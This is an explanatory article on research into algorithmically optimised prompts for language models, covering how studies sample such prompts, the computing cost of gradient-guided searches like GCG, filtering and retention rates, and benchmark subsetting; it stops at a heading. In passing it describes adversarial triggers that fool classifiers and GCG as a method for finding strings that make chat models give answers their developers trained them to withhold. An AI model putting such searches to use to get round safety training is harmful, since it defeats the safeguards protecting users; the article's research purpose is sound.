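# How far results from small sets of optimised prompts generalise

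## Optimised prompts and the conclusions drawn from them

An optimised prompt is input text for a language model, written by an algorithm rather than a person. The algorithm starts from some initial text and replaces parts of it, step by step, until the model produces a target output that the researcher chose beforehand. Some researchers use the term "autoprompt" or "machine-generated prompt" instead. These prompts mostly look like gibberish, yet they often work better than sensible instructions, and researchers collect them to find out what language models know and how they process text. The search is slow on large models, so the collections tend to be small and to come from small models. How far conclusions drawn from such a collection generalise has to be measured.

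### A garbled prompt about stars

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) sampled 100 responses to the instruction "Describe the star formation process." from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. They then searched for a different prompt that would make those responses as probable as possible, and found "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect". They call such a string the evil twin of the natural prompt. They also showed the responses to GPT-4, a much larger commercial model, and asked it what the prompt might have been. GPT-4 proposed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which most readers would accept as a fair paraphrase. On the researchers' measure of distance from the original prompt, where 0 means no difference, the garbled string scored 4.4 and the paraphrase 16.3.

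What the measure compares is probabilities. A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and other symbols from a fixed vocabulary (32,000 of them in Vicuna's case). After any sequence of tokens the model computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The parameters, adjustable numbers whose values training settles, determine these probabilities, and people usually state the size of a model as its number of parameters: seven billion for Vicuna-7B. Multiplying the probabilities along a text d of m tokens gives the probability of the whole text after a prompt p:

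P(d | p) = P(d₁ | p) × P(d₂ | p, d₁) × … × P(dₘ | p, d₁, …, dₘ₋₁)

If three tokens in a row have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the sequence has a probability of 0.02. Such products soon become tiny, so researchers work with their logarithms.

Two objectives are common. One is to maximise the probability of a single fixed continuation. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, let a model called Pythia-6.9B finish fragments of Wikipedia sentences and then searched for ten tokens that would produce exactly the same ending. A fragment that stops at "Robert Humanick of Slant Magazine wrote," and an opening quotation mark led the model to "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." So did a string that begins "pulls proper Ryan SP 184 critics". Written for a continuation t₁, …, tₘ and a prompt of n tokens, the task is:

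minimise −log P(t₁, …, tₘ | p₁, …, pₙ) over all choices of p₁, …, pₙ

The star-formation search used the other objective, which is to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the outputs that two prompts induce. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. With q for the natural prompt, p for the candidate and d₁, …, dₖ for k outputs sampled from the model after q, the estimate is:

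KL(q ‖ p) ≈ (1/k) × Σᵢ [log P(dᵢ | q) − log P(dᵢ | p)]

The term with q doesn't depend on p, so the search can ignore it and maximise the probability of the sampled outputs. With one output instead of a hundred, this is the fixed-continuation objective. Success is easier to define for a fixed continuation, which either appears or doesn't, than for a divergence, which is a matter of degree and requires someone to choose a cut-off.

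If the scores use natural logarithms, a divergence of 4.4 means that a typical response is about 80 times less probable after the twin than after the original instruction. For the paraphrase, the factor is about 12 million. The twin is therefore well short of equivalent to the original. The paraphrase may be less bad than it looks, because the measure compares outputs word for word, and a response that opens by echoing the original instruction will be improbable after any rewording, however faithful.

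### From fooling classifiers to studying models

Nobody can test every candidate, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ different ten-token prompts. A gradient-guided search instead uses the model's derivatives (its gradient) to estimate how much each possible swap would change the result, then runs the model on the most promising swaps. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used gradients in this way to fool a news classifier that worked on single characters. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a report on Soweto's hundredth birthday switched the classifier's label from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) looked for short sequences that work in front of any input. Adding the words "zoning tapping fiennes" cut a classifier's accuracy on favourable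 film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of search to find prompts that draw out correct answers. Zou and colleagues (2023) built Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, to find strings that make chat models give answers their developers had trained them to withhold. GCG considers swaps at every position of the prompt. Most recent studies of optimised prompts use GCG or a variant of it, including many that have nothing to do with attacks.

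One use of optimised prompts is to extract facts from a model. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, pointed out that a model may fail on one phrasing of a question and succeed on another, so the score from any single prompt is only a lower bound on what the model knows. A better prompt raises the bound. For BERT, a model of 110 million parameters that fills in blanks, Shin and colleagues raised it from 34.1% of the facts in a standard test, with the best earlier single prompts, to 43.3%. The gain was very uneven. BERT gave the right genre in 0.75% of cases with the hand-written prompt "[X] plays [Y] music" and in 55.4% with the optimised one, but for "[X] is the capital of [Y]" the hand-written prompt did better, by 73.9% to 40.2%. The lower-bound argument holds only if the search does not put answers into the prompt. Shin and colleagues therefore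 excluded proper nouns and the answers in the training data from their prompts, but they still warn that, where one answer dominates the data, the search often just makes that answer more likely.

Optimised prompts can also be used for auditing. Wallace and colleagues examined models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They took pairs in which the second sentence followed from the first and put the word "nobody" in front of the second. One model then labelled 99.43% of these pairs as contradictions. The word matched a known quirk of the training data, and the search had found it without being given any information about that quirk.

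The most relevant studies examine how models process text that no person would write. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, compared optimised with human-written prompts on two models from the OPT family. On the smaller model, optimised prompts gave 43.4% correct answers and human-written ones 29.5%, although the optimised text was far less predictable to the model, and the two kinds of prompt activated largely different units. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, reported that optimised prompts consist mainly of nouns and punctuation and rely on tokens that are rare in the training data. These are claims about how language models work in general, so it matters exactly what the researchers sampled.

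### Four samples in every study

Researchers who study optimised prompts sample target outputs, prompts for each target, search methods, and models, though they often don't describe this as sampling. Their choices vary a good deal.

| Study | Target outputs | Prompts sought per target | Search | Models searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kervadec and colleagues | Correct answers in fact-retrieval tasks | Ten, from different random starts | AutoPrompt | Two OPT models, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters |
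| Melamed and colleagues, 2023 | 100 outputs sampled after each natural prompt | One per variant of the search | GCG, several variants | Eleven, up to about 7 billion parameters |
| Rakotonirina and colleagues | One short sentence ending | One | One variant of GCG | Six, from 1 to 12 billion parameters |
| Melamed and colleagues, 2025 | Outputs sampled after each natural prompt | One | GCG | 17 open models, up to 3 billion parameters, and a small one trained for the study |

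The abstract of *Evil twins are not that evil* suggests that "autoprompts emerge naturally from the way LMs process linguistic inputs in general". The evidence is that deleting and replacing tokens has similar effects on optimised prompts and on ordinary text. As worded, this claim assumes that results for a few words that finish a Wikipedia sentence apply to everything one might want a model to output, including computer code and page-long answers. It also assumes that the single prompt the search returned for each ending resembles the others it might have returned, that findings about GCG's prompts apply to prompts from other search methods, and that the six models represent LMs in general.

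The starting point of a search can change the prompt it returns. For the prompt "How can cities become more eco-friendly?", Melamed and colleagues reached a divergence of 9.7 when they started from arbitrary tokens and 3.6 when they started from GPT-4's guess. The choice of models is also far from random, because a gradient-guided search needs access to the parameters, which the developers of many leading models don't release. Rakotonirina and colleagues acknowledge that they only had the computing time for six models and one variant of the algorithm. They expect their conclusions to hold for other searches, but say this should be checked.

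### Transfer and replication

There are two easily confused ways to test whether a finding extends beyond the model it came from. To test prompt transfer, researchers take a string found on one model, the source model, and try it on another, the receiving model. Wallace and colleagues found a trigger on the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and showed that it also worked on the 345-million version. To test whether a pattern replicates, researchers must search for new prompts on each model. Rakotonirina and colleagues built a separate set of prompts for each of their six models and checked whether the same regularities appeared each time, such as whether the last token of a prompt matters more than the rest.

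Neither result implies the other. Every model might depend heavily on the last token of its optimised prompts even if no prompt found on one model worked on another. Conversely, a string might work on two models because both learned from the same data, as all the models in the Pythia family did, and this would tell us little about models with a different training history.

Rakotonirina and colleagues cite the star-formation twin as a case in which "several modern LMs" are more likely to give information about star formation after the garbled string than after the paraphrase. The scores of 4.4 and 16.3 were measured on Vicuna-7B. Melamed and colleagues tested whether the twins transferred to the other models by having GPT-4 grade how well the responses answered the original prompts. They did not include the paraphrases in that test, so the comparison between twin and paraphrase has been shown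 only for Vicuna-7B.

### What a 95% interval covers

Even on a single model, a result depends on which prompts happened to be in the sample. Melamed and colleagues shuffled the tokens of 100 natural prompts and of their twins on Vicuna-7B and recorded which member of each pair the shuffling affected more. With twins from searches that began at arbitrary tokens, it was the natural prompt in 52% of the pairs. Another 100 prompts from the same source would have given a slightly different figure, and a 95% confidence interval expresses by how much such figures tend to vary. It is a range computed by a rule that, over many repetitions of the sampling, would take in the true share about 95 times in 100. For n independent yes-or-no results with a share s of yes, the usual approximation is:

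s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

With 100 results and a share near one half, the square root is 0.05, so the interval extends about 10 points either way. Melamed and colleagues used an exact method instead of this approximation and give 42% to 62%. The data are therefore compatible with natural prompts being somewhat less sensitive to order than their twins, equally sensitive, or somewhat more sensitive.

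The interval accounts only for chance variation in which prompts were sampled. When the searches on Vicuna-7B began from GPT-4's guesses, the share fell to 39%, with an interval from 29% to 48%, entirely below one half. Melamed and colleagues summarise the Vicuna results as showing no significant difference, which fits the 52% better than the 39%. Changing the model has a much larger effect. Also starting from GPT-4's guesses, the same test gave 97% on Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, and 25% on Mistral-7B-Instruct. Both intervals are narrow, and neither comes close to the other model's result.

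## Why searching for prompts is expensive on large models

Researchers could narrow their confidence intervals by finding more prompts, and test their claims on more models by running more searches. Both take computing time, and each search takes more on a larger model. GCG repeats the same procedure for a few dozen to a thousand iterations, so the computing time for a search depends largely on how long each iteration takes.

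### One iteration of GCG

Rakotonirina and colleagues used ten-token prompts on Pythia-6.9B, with continuations averaging 8.4 tokens. Each iteration starts from the current prompt and its loss, which is the negative log-probability that the search minimises.

The first step is to estimate which swaps would lower the loss. A model looks up each token in a table, the embedding matrix, and works with the row of numbers it finds there. A look-up has no derivative. The description of GCG in *ADAPT* (2026), a study that searches for text to activate chosen features inside a model, gives the way round this. Looking up row i has the same result as multiplying the matrix by a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in place i and zeros everywhere else, and a multiplication does have a derivative. So the researcher runs the model forwards once to get the loss, then backwards once to get the derivative of the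 loss with respect to every entry of the ten one-hot vectors. Write gᵢ(b) for the derivative that belongs to token b at position i. If token a stands there now, then:

change in loss from putting b in place of a ≈ gᵢ(b) − gᵢ(a)

Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so for a prompt of about ten tokens, one backward pass yields estimates for about half a million single-token swaps. These estimates are rough because a derivative describes the effect of a very small change, and replacing one token with another is a large change.

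GCG therefore uses them only to draw up a shortlist. Rakotonirina and colleagues kept the 256 most promising tokens at each position, which makes 2,560 possible swaps, and drew 256 of these at random. Applying each swap to the current prompt gave a candidate with one token changed. They then ran the model forwards on every candidate, followed by the target output, and took the candidate with the lowest loss as the new current prompt. In the version described in *Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024), the best candidate replaces the current prompt even if its loss is higher.

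The search can test the 256 candidates within an iteration in parallel, but it must run the iterations one after another because each starts from the result of the last. Over 50 iterations, it tests at most 12,800 candidates.

### Counting the operations

In a forward pass, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with N parameters thus needs about 2NL operations for L tokens. This is the standard rule, and *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (2025) adds that a computation with a backward pass costs about three times as much as a forward pass alone. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) has the same figures, 2N operations per token forwards and 6N for a token that receives gradients. With B candidates and T iterations, a search costs:

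gradient step: 3 × 2NL

testing the candidates: B × 2NL

whole search: 2NL(B + 3)T

For Pythia-6.9B, L is 10 + 8.4 = 18.4 tokens, and the formula gives:

2 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × 18.4 × 259 × 50 ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁵ operations

The gradient accounts for about 1% of this compute, and testing candidates accounts for the rest. Even 1% is probably too high. The estimate that a gradient takes three times the compute of a forward pass comes from training, where the backward pass must also work out how to change the weights (the parameters). In a prompt search the weights stay fixed, and *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) counts the same compute for the backward pass as for the forward pass through the fixed part of a model. That would make the factor two, which hardly changes the total with 256 candidates.

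The total is proportional to both the number of iterations and the number of tokens. Cherepanova and Zou optimised 20 tokens over 1,000 iterations. On Pythia-6.9B, with continuations of the same length as before, that would take about 10¹⁷ operations, 31 times the earlier total.

The choice of objective matters more. In their 2023 study, Melamed and colleagues scored every candidate on 100 outputs to estimate the KL divergence. If those outputs were as short as Rakotonirina's continuations, a search on a model of this size would already take 3.3 × 10¹⁷ operations. Chat models usually write longer outputs. With 100 tokens per output, the model must process 11,000 tokens per candidate, compared with 18.4 in the fixed-continuation search, so the search takes about 600 times as many operations. Scoring fewer outputs would take less computation but make the divergence estimate noisier.

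### From operations to GPU-hours

Rakotonirina and colleagues ran their experiments on Nvidia A30 graphics cards. According to Nvidia's specification, each card can perform at most about 165 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. At that rate, one card would finish the search in 20 seconds for the 6.9-billion-parameter model and in about four seconds for Pythia-1.4B.

The reported figure is far higher. The searches on Pythia-1.4B took about 600 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one card running for one hour) and produced 2,473 prompts that met the success criterion. That is nearly 15 minutes per kept prompt, some 200 times the ideal. Some of the gap must come from failed searches, and some from cards running below their maximum speed, as they nearly always do, particularly on short texts. Rakotonirina and colleagues don't report how much of the 600 hours went to failed searches or how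 fully the hardware was used. The total may also include trial runs.

For the other five models, they write only that compute demand was "comparable", although they "had to settle for smaller autoprompt sets". If this means about 600 GPU-hours of search on each model, the implied costs are as follows (OLMo is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI).

| Model | Prompts kept | Implied GPU-hours per kept prompt |
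|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,473 | 0.24 |
| OLMo-1B | 500 | 1.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 208 | 2.9 |
| Pythia-12B | 129 | 4.7 |
| OLMo-7B | 115 | 5.2 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 104 | 5.8 |

These figures are orders of magnitude at best, since "comparable" is vague and may also cover the experiments that followed the search. Within the Pythia family, the implied GPU time rises faster than the formula predicts. From 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, the operations per search increase about eightfold, while the implied GPU time per kept prompt increases about nineteenfold. Either a higher failure rate on the larger model or less efficient use of the GPUs would explain the difference. Model size can't be the only factor, because the implied GPU time per prompt is five times as high for OLMo-1B, the smallest of the six models, as for Pythia-1.4B.

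These searches are within the means of a large laboratory. The cluster had 55 GPUs, so it could complete 600 GPU-hours of work in 11 hours. At the implied rate, finding 2,473 prompts for Pythia-12B would take the whole cluster about nine days. The size of the set, 129 prompts, therefore had more to do with one university group's budget than with any hard limit.

A faster search would also reduce only part of the computation in such a study. On Pythia-1.4B, the pruning, replacement and shuffling experiments took another 1,500 GPU-hours, two and a half times as much as the search. In the replacement experiment, Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 different tokens at every remaining position of each prompt, which produced nearly 90,000 variants per prompt, compared with 12,800 candidates in the search that found it.

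### Memory

Memory is a stricter limit than speed, because a model has to fit in memory to run at all. An A30 GPU has 24 GB of memory. At 16-bit precision, each parameter takes up two bytes, so the weights take up 2.8 GB for Pythia-1.4B, 13.8 GB for Pythia-6.9B and 24 GB for Pythia-12B. Since the weights of Pythia-12B alone would fill the card, researchers have to divide the model between cards or store its weights at lower precision to search on it.

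The backward pass also needs memory, because the software must keep intermediate results from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them, though these are small for 18 tokens. It doesn't need to store gradients for the weights, because the weights don't change, but common software computes them anyway unless the researcher switches this off. These gradients take up as much memory as the weights. For Pythia-6.9B, the weights and gradients together would take up 27.6 GB, more than the card holds.

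How much memory the candidates take depends on the objective. At each position the model outputs one number for every token in the vocabulary. For 256 candidates of 18 tokens, these numbers take up about half a gigabyte. With 100 outputs of 100 tokens per candidate and Vicuna's vocabulary of 32,000, they take up more than 160 GB. The researcher then has to process the candidates in small groups, which gives the same result but takes longer. Melamed and colleagues (2025) gave memory and compute as their reasons for stopping at 3 billion parameters.

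### The largest open models, and closed ones

The models discussed so far use every parameter to process every token. Many of the largest current models instead have a mixture-of-experts design, in which much of the model is divided into parallel sub-networks (the experts) and each token passes through only a few of them. One example is Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral. news.at's article *Mistral Large 4* reports that the weights have been available for download since 29 October 2026, and that each step uses four of the model's 128 experts plus one that is always active. Mistral (2026) gives a total of 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active for any one token. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* gave an earlier figure of 49 billion active parameters when the company offered a preview on 6 October, before training had finished.

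The number of operations depends on the active parameters. By the formula, the search that takes 3.3 × 10¹⁵ operations on Pythia-6.9B would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ on Mistral Large 4, between seven and eight times as many. Memory depends on the total parameters, because any expert may be needed for the next token. At 16-bit precision, the weights take up 2.1 terabytes, which would fill 88 A30 cards, more than Rakotonirina's whole cluster has. At 4-bit precision, they would still fill 22 cards. According to Journal du Net, Mistral planned compressed versions that would fit on four to eight of Nvidia's much larger B200 or B300 cards, but that set-up is for using the model, and a gradient-guided search must also backpropagate through it.

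It is also unclear how well such a search would work. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, list mixture-of-experts models among the designs on which they have not tried their gradient-based search. The search may work less well on these models because the gradient estimates the effect of a swap as if the same experts stayed in use, while a real swap can send the text through different ones. GCG would still identify bad candidates when it ran the model on them, but its shortlist might contain fewer good ones.

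The obstacle with closed models is access, because nobody outside the company can compute a gradient. Processing the 12,800 candidates of a short search would cost only about 16 cents at Mistral's list price of $0.70 per million input tokens. But the service would have to return the probability of a given continuation, and without gradients the researcher would be choosing blindly among half a million swaps at every iteration. Melamed and colleagues instead found their prompts on open models and then tried them on closed ones, so their closed-model results measure how well prompts transfer.

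### Cheaper searches

Some ways to reduce computation don't change the result of the search. In models of this kind, the computation for a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. If a candidate first differs from the current prompt at the seventh token, the software can reuse stored results for the first six. With ten prompt tokens and a continuation of 8.4 tokens, this saves about a quarter of the computation on average. It saves much more if a long fixed text precedes the prompt.

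Larger savings come from testing fewer candidates on the large model. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, had a small "draft" model score all the candidates and the large model score only a small sample at first. If the two models agree closely on that sample, the method uses the draft model's scores to discard most of the candidates, and it keeps more if they disagree. The large model then scores the survivors. With a draft model of 124 million parameters, a large model of 6.9 billion, 16 candidates in the sample and 32 survivors, an iteration would take about as much computation as 56 forward passes of the large model, instead of 259. However, the search can miss a candidate that scores well only on the large model. It may also favour prompts that suit both models, which would matter in studies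 of prompt transfer because the search itself would have selected for transfer.

A warm start begins the search from a sensible guess instead of arbitrary tokens, so each iteration takes the same compute but makes more progress. On Vicuna-7B, starting from GPT-4's guess gave a lower divergence than an arbitrary start for about 90 of the 100 prompts that Melamed and colleagues tried in 2023. However, the optimised prompts can keep much of GPT-4's wording. For "When were atomic weapons first used?", GPT-4 had suggested a question about the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945, and the optimised prompt still contains "first ever atomic", most of the word "Hiroshima" and the digits "19". The search from arbitrary tokens produced a jumble of Spanish, Russian and other fragments. For a question about the saying "I see not the waves but the hand of God", the warm-started result is almost identical to GPT-4's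 guess, and both score 1.2. Studying such a prompt therefore largely means studying GPT-4's English, which may be part of why the shuffling test on Vicuna gave 39% with warm starts and 52% without.

Skapars and colleagues' method, SODA, uses gradient descent instead of testing candidates. Each position holds a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary, so SODA can adjust the weights by following the derivative directly. After each adjustment, it takes the highest-weighted token at each position and checks whether those tokens solve the problem. An iteration needs one backward and two forward passes, and takes about a sixty-fifth of the computation of a GCG iteration with 256 candidates.

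Their experiments showed a large gain, but on a different task, which was to recover the exact input given to the model. On a model of 33 million parameters, with inputs of one to ten random tokens and the model's full set of scores for the next token, SODA recovered 79.5% of the inputs, while GCG recovered 11.8% in a similar computing time. With only 25 tokens of output text to go on, which is closer to the fixed-continuation objective, SODA recovered 3.6% and GCG recovered 1.7%. A garbled prompt that produced the right text would have counted as a failure, so it is still unclear how much faster SODA would be at finding evil twins.

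Timings from Skapars and colleagues also show that speed depends only loosely on the number of operations. A thousand iterations took about 30 seconds on a model with 85 million parameters. On a model with 3 billion, a hundred thousand iterations took 24.7 minutes, an average of about 15 seconds per thousand. The use of two types of graphics card may explain part of the difference, but the timings suggest that parameter counts alone don't reliably predict GPU-hours.

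*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes a search that needs even less computation. It works through the text one position at a time and tests real tokens only once per position. It can do this because it has the model's internal state at every position of the text it is looking for. Someone who starts from a target output doesn't have those states.

The last approach is to train a second model to propose prompts, after which each new prompt takes almost no computation. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, trained T5-base, a model of about 220 million parameters, to reconstruct a prompt from the probabilities in the output. They made 100 passes over a dataset of about 2 million instructions. Assuming 50 tokens per example, the training took roughly 10¹⁹ operations, as much as several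 thousand of the short searches on Pythia-6.9B. That is worthwhile only for someone who wants thousands of prompts, and success is far from assured. A smaller generator that Skapars and colleagues trained on 360,000 random inputs recovered 3.9%, while SODA recovered 79.5%. A generator trained on human instructions will also tend to propose readable prompts, which doesn't help researchers who want to know why models respond to gibberish.

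## How the small sets are put together

Researchers usually filter a set of optimised prompts twice. They choose which target outputs to try before the search, and most discard the failed searches afterwards. Four studies filtered their sets in quite different ways.

| Study | Raw material | Searches attempted | Rule for keeping a result | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakotonirina and colleagues | 25,000 Wikipedia fragments, about 5,000 after filtering | Not reported | The model reproduces the exact continuation within 50 iterations | Pythia: 2,473 (1.4B), 208 (6.9B), 129 (12B). OLMo: 500 (1B), 115 (7B), 104 (7B-Instruct) |
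| Melamed and colleagues, 2025 | 300 texts from each of four datasets | 1,200 per open model | KL divergence of at most 10 | 532 to 1,156 per open model |
| Melamed and colleagues, 2023 | 100 random instructions from the Alpaca dataset for Vicuna-7B, 100 texts from other datasets for each further model | 100 per model and search variant | None | All |
| Kervadec and colleagues | 41 types of fact | 410 per model | At least one prompt of every kind exceeds 10% accuracy on that type of fact | About 174 prompts for 21 types (350M), about 214 for 24 types (1.3B) |

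### From 25,000 fragments to 208 prompts

Rakotonirina and colleagues began with random stretches of English Wikipedia, each 35 to 80 words and punctuation marks long. The model continued each one, always taking the most probable next token, until it reached the end of the sentence or 25 tokens. The researchers dropped continuations of fewer than four tokens. They also dropped those that closely matched the real Wikipedia text, because they wanted sentences the model had generated rather than memorised. This left about 5,000 fragments, a fifth of the original material, before any search began.

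Each model wrote its own continuations, so the six sets have different target outputs, and the filters may not have left 5,000 fragments for every model.

A prompt was kept only if it produced every token of the target continuation. One that got seven of eight tokens right counted as a failure, which probably favours short continuations. The continuations in the final sets average between 7.9 and 9.4 tokens, depending on the model. With fewer than ten prompt tokens, the search usually couldn't find the target, and any tokens beyond ten had no effect.

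Rakotonirina and colleagues don't report how many searches they attempted on each model. If they tried 5,000 on every one, they kept 49% of the results for Pythia-1.4B, 4% for Pythia-6.9B and under 3% for Pythia-12B. But searches take a long time on large models, so they may have stopped early. Suppose they tried all 5,000 on Pythia-1.4B and then spent the same computing time on Pythia-6.9B, where a search takes about five times as long. They would have attempted about 1,000 searches there, and the 208 prompts they kept would be 21% of them. The published numbers are compatible with both cases, so these prompts could be the easiest twenty-fifth of the attempts or the easiest fifth, and the difference affects any conclusion drawn from them.

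### Retention rates by model

The retention rate is the share of attempted searches whose results met the study's success threshold and were kept in the set. It is easy to work out for the 2025 study by Melamed and colleagues. They drew 300 texts each from WikiText-103, which contains Wikipedia text, and from the instruction collections Alpaca, OpenHermes-2.5 and Dolly-15k. For each of 17 open models, they ran searches of up to 500 iterations, stopping early if the divergence fell to 5, and kept every result at 10 or below. At a divergence of 10, a typical output is about 22,000 times less probable after the optimised prompt than after the original, so some of the prompts kept as "twins" match the originals only loosely.

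Of 20,400 searches, 15,609 (77%) passed. Pass rates for individual models range from 44% to 96%. In the table, "instruction-tuned" means that the developer trained the base model further to follow instructions.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 95% | 90% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 89% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 56% | 90% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 74% | 64% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 93% | not searched |
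| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44% | 90% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 74% | 57% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 96% | 89% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53% | 52% |

Among the base models, retention falls with size in all three families that have more than one size. The instruction-tuned versions are less regular. For Qwen2.5, almost the same number of prompts were retained at 0.5 billion parameters (1,081) as at 1.5 billion (1,079). For SmolLM2, retention rose by three percentage points between 135 and 360 million parameters, then fell to 57% at 1.7 billion. That rise is unlikely to be due to chance, because with 1,200 searches on each model, its 95% interval runs from about one to about five points.

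Model size predicts very little about the pass rate across families. Gemma-2-2B has the highest rate in the table, while the base version of the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B has a rate just over 50%. The smallest model, which the researchers trained themselves on simple children's stories, has the lowest rate in the study. It has about the dimensions of a 70-million-parameter Pythia, and 2,043 of its 5,000 searches passed, or 41%. It is hard to compare with the other models because it has a vocabulary of whole words and its target outputs were stories.

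Retention rates also depend on more than the model. In 2023, Melamed and colleagues ran searches on Pythia-1.4B for 100 sentences from HellaSwag, a dataset of everyday situations, and reached an average divergence of 18.2, with a standard deviation of 5.6. Most of those prompts would have failed the later cut-off of 10, yet 93% of the prompts for the same model passed it in 2025. The texts were different, and some of the 2023 searches ran for only 50 or 100 iterations. The length of the outputs may also matter, because divergence adds up over tokens, so the same cut-off is stricter for a page than for a sentence.

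The 2023 study had no cut-off, so its results include the failures. Of the first twelve instructions in the full list for Vicuna-7B, the search came within 10 for three when it started from arbitrary tokens and for eight when it started from GPT-4's guesses. For the question about the hand of God, the search from arbitrary tokens ended at 36.8. The 2023 set therefore represents the full range of the search's output, including many strings that hardly work, while the 2025 set represents only its successes.

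Kervadec and colleagues defined success by whether the model gave correct answers, and they kept more optimised templates for the larger model. Their facts come in 41 types, or relations, such as which continent a place belongs to. Ten searches for each relation produced ten five-token templates, which in the continent example can be combined with the name of any place. A relation stayed in the study only if at least one template of each of three kinds exceeded 10% accuracy: human-written templates, optimised ones, and sequences of numerical vectors that correspond to no tokens. OPT-350M retained 21 relations with an average of 8.3 optimised templates each, about 42% of the 410 searches. OPT-1.3B retained 24 relations with 8.9 each, or 52%. A larger model has presumably learned more facts, so more of its searches can succeed. In the other studies, the target was the model's own output, and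 a larger model had no such advantage.

The rule also excludes any relation on which every human-written template failed, even if the optimised ones did well. Such relations would have been among the more interesting cases.

### Choosing a subset of a benchmark

None of these researchers could decide which searches would succeed. People who shorten benchmarks have more control, because a benchmark is a fixed list of test questions that all exist beforehand. Anyone can check a subset by comparing its result with the full score. The motive is again to save compute. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) cites a figure of more than 4,000 GPU-hours for running one model on HELM, a collection of tests. That is nearly seven times what all the searches on Pythia-1.4B took.

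The simplest subset is a random one. If a model answers about half of all questions correctly, its score on 100 random questions will differ from its score on the full benchmark by about four points on average. Stratified sampling reduces the error somewhat by fixing how many questions come from each part of the benchmark. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. A stratified sample of 100 takes two questions from each of 43 subjects and one from each of the other 14. This covers every subject, but the questions within each subject are still chosen at random.

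Researchers can also select items by content, either by grouping them by meaning and taking one from each group, or by repeatedly adding the item least like those already chosen. How well this works depends on whether items with similar content are similarly difficult for models. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) applied the second method to whole datasets. The method preserved the ranking of models better than random subsets did for time-series classification, but made little difference for recommender systems. *A Taxonomy and Taxonomy-Guided Benchmark Reduction for Spreadsheet Tasks* (2026) found that selecting for variety alone gave the widest coverage but poor predictions. Variety helped when it was used to choose between candidates that already predicted about equally well.

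Anchor items rely on the answers of models that have already taken the whole test. In the version by Maia Polo and colleagues, each question gets a list of ones and zeros that records which of the old models answered it correctly. A clustering algorithm sorts the questions into, say, 100 groups with similar lists, and the question nearest the centre of each group becomes its anchor. A new model answers only the anchors. With wᵢ for the share of all questions that belong to group i, and yᵢ equal to 1 if the model gets that anchor right and 0 otherwise, the estimate is:

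estimated score = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w₁₀₀y₁₀₀

If an anchor stands for 300 of the 14,000 questions, a correct answer to it adds 2.1 points.

With about 300 old models, the lists are long and full of coincidences. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore also tried item response theory, or IRT, which psychologists developed for examinations. It describes model l by a set of abilities θₗ, and question i by the abilities it calls for, αᵢ, and a difficulty βᵢ:

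P(model l answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ·θₗ + βᵢ))

The researchers estimate αᵢ and βᵢ from the old models' answers and cluster the questions by these values, at most 16 numbers per question. The formula has a second use, because once a new model has answered a few questions, it gives a probability of success on all the others. This prediction is steady but will be biased if the formula is wrong, whereas the score on the questions actually asked is noisy but roughly unbiased. The final estimate is a mixture of the two, in which the observed score has the weight:

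λ = b² / (σ²/n + b²)

Here b is the typical bias of the prediction, σ² is the variance of single answers and n is the number of questions asked. If the sample is random, b is three points and σ² is 0.25, the observed score gets about a quarter of the weight at 100 questions and more than three-quarters at 1,000.

With 100 questions per test, the best methods estimated the full score to within about two points on average on all four benchmarks in the study. On MMLU, the error stayed below four points for all but one of 99 test models, and that model was very weak. Much of this accuracy may come from the prediction rather than the choice of questions. *SparseEval* (2026), which had results from 5,000 models, reports average errors on the science test ARC when the anchors are random and a small neural network estimates the full score from the answers. The error was 3.1 points with 20 questions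 and 1.3 with 100. A plain average of 100 random answers would typically be off by three or four points.

Safety evaluations also use fixed lists. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) examined six evaluations with between 100 and 11,435 items, many of which test similar behaviour. Fixed subsets saved 80% to 99.8% of the cost.

### When old models choose the questions

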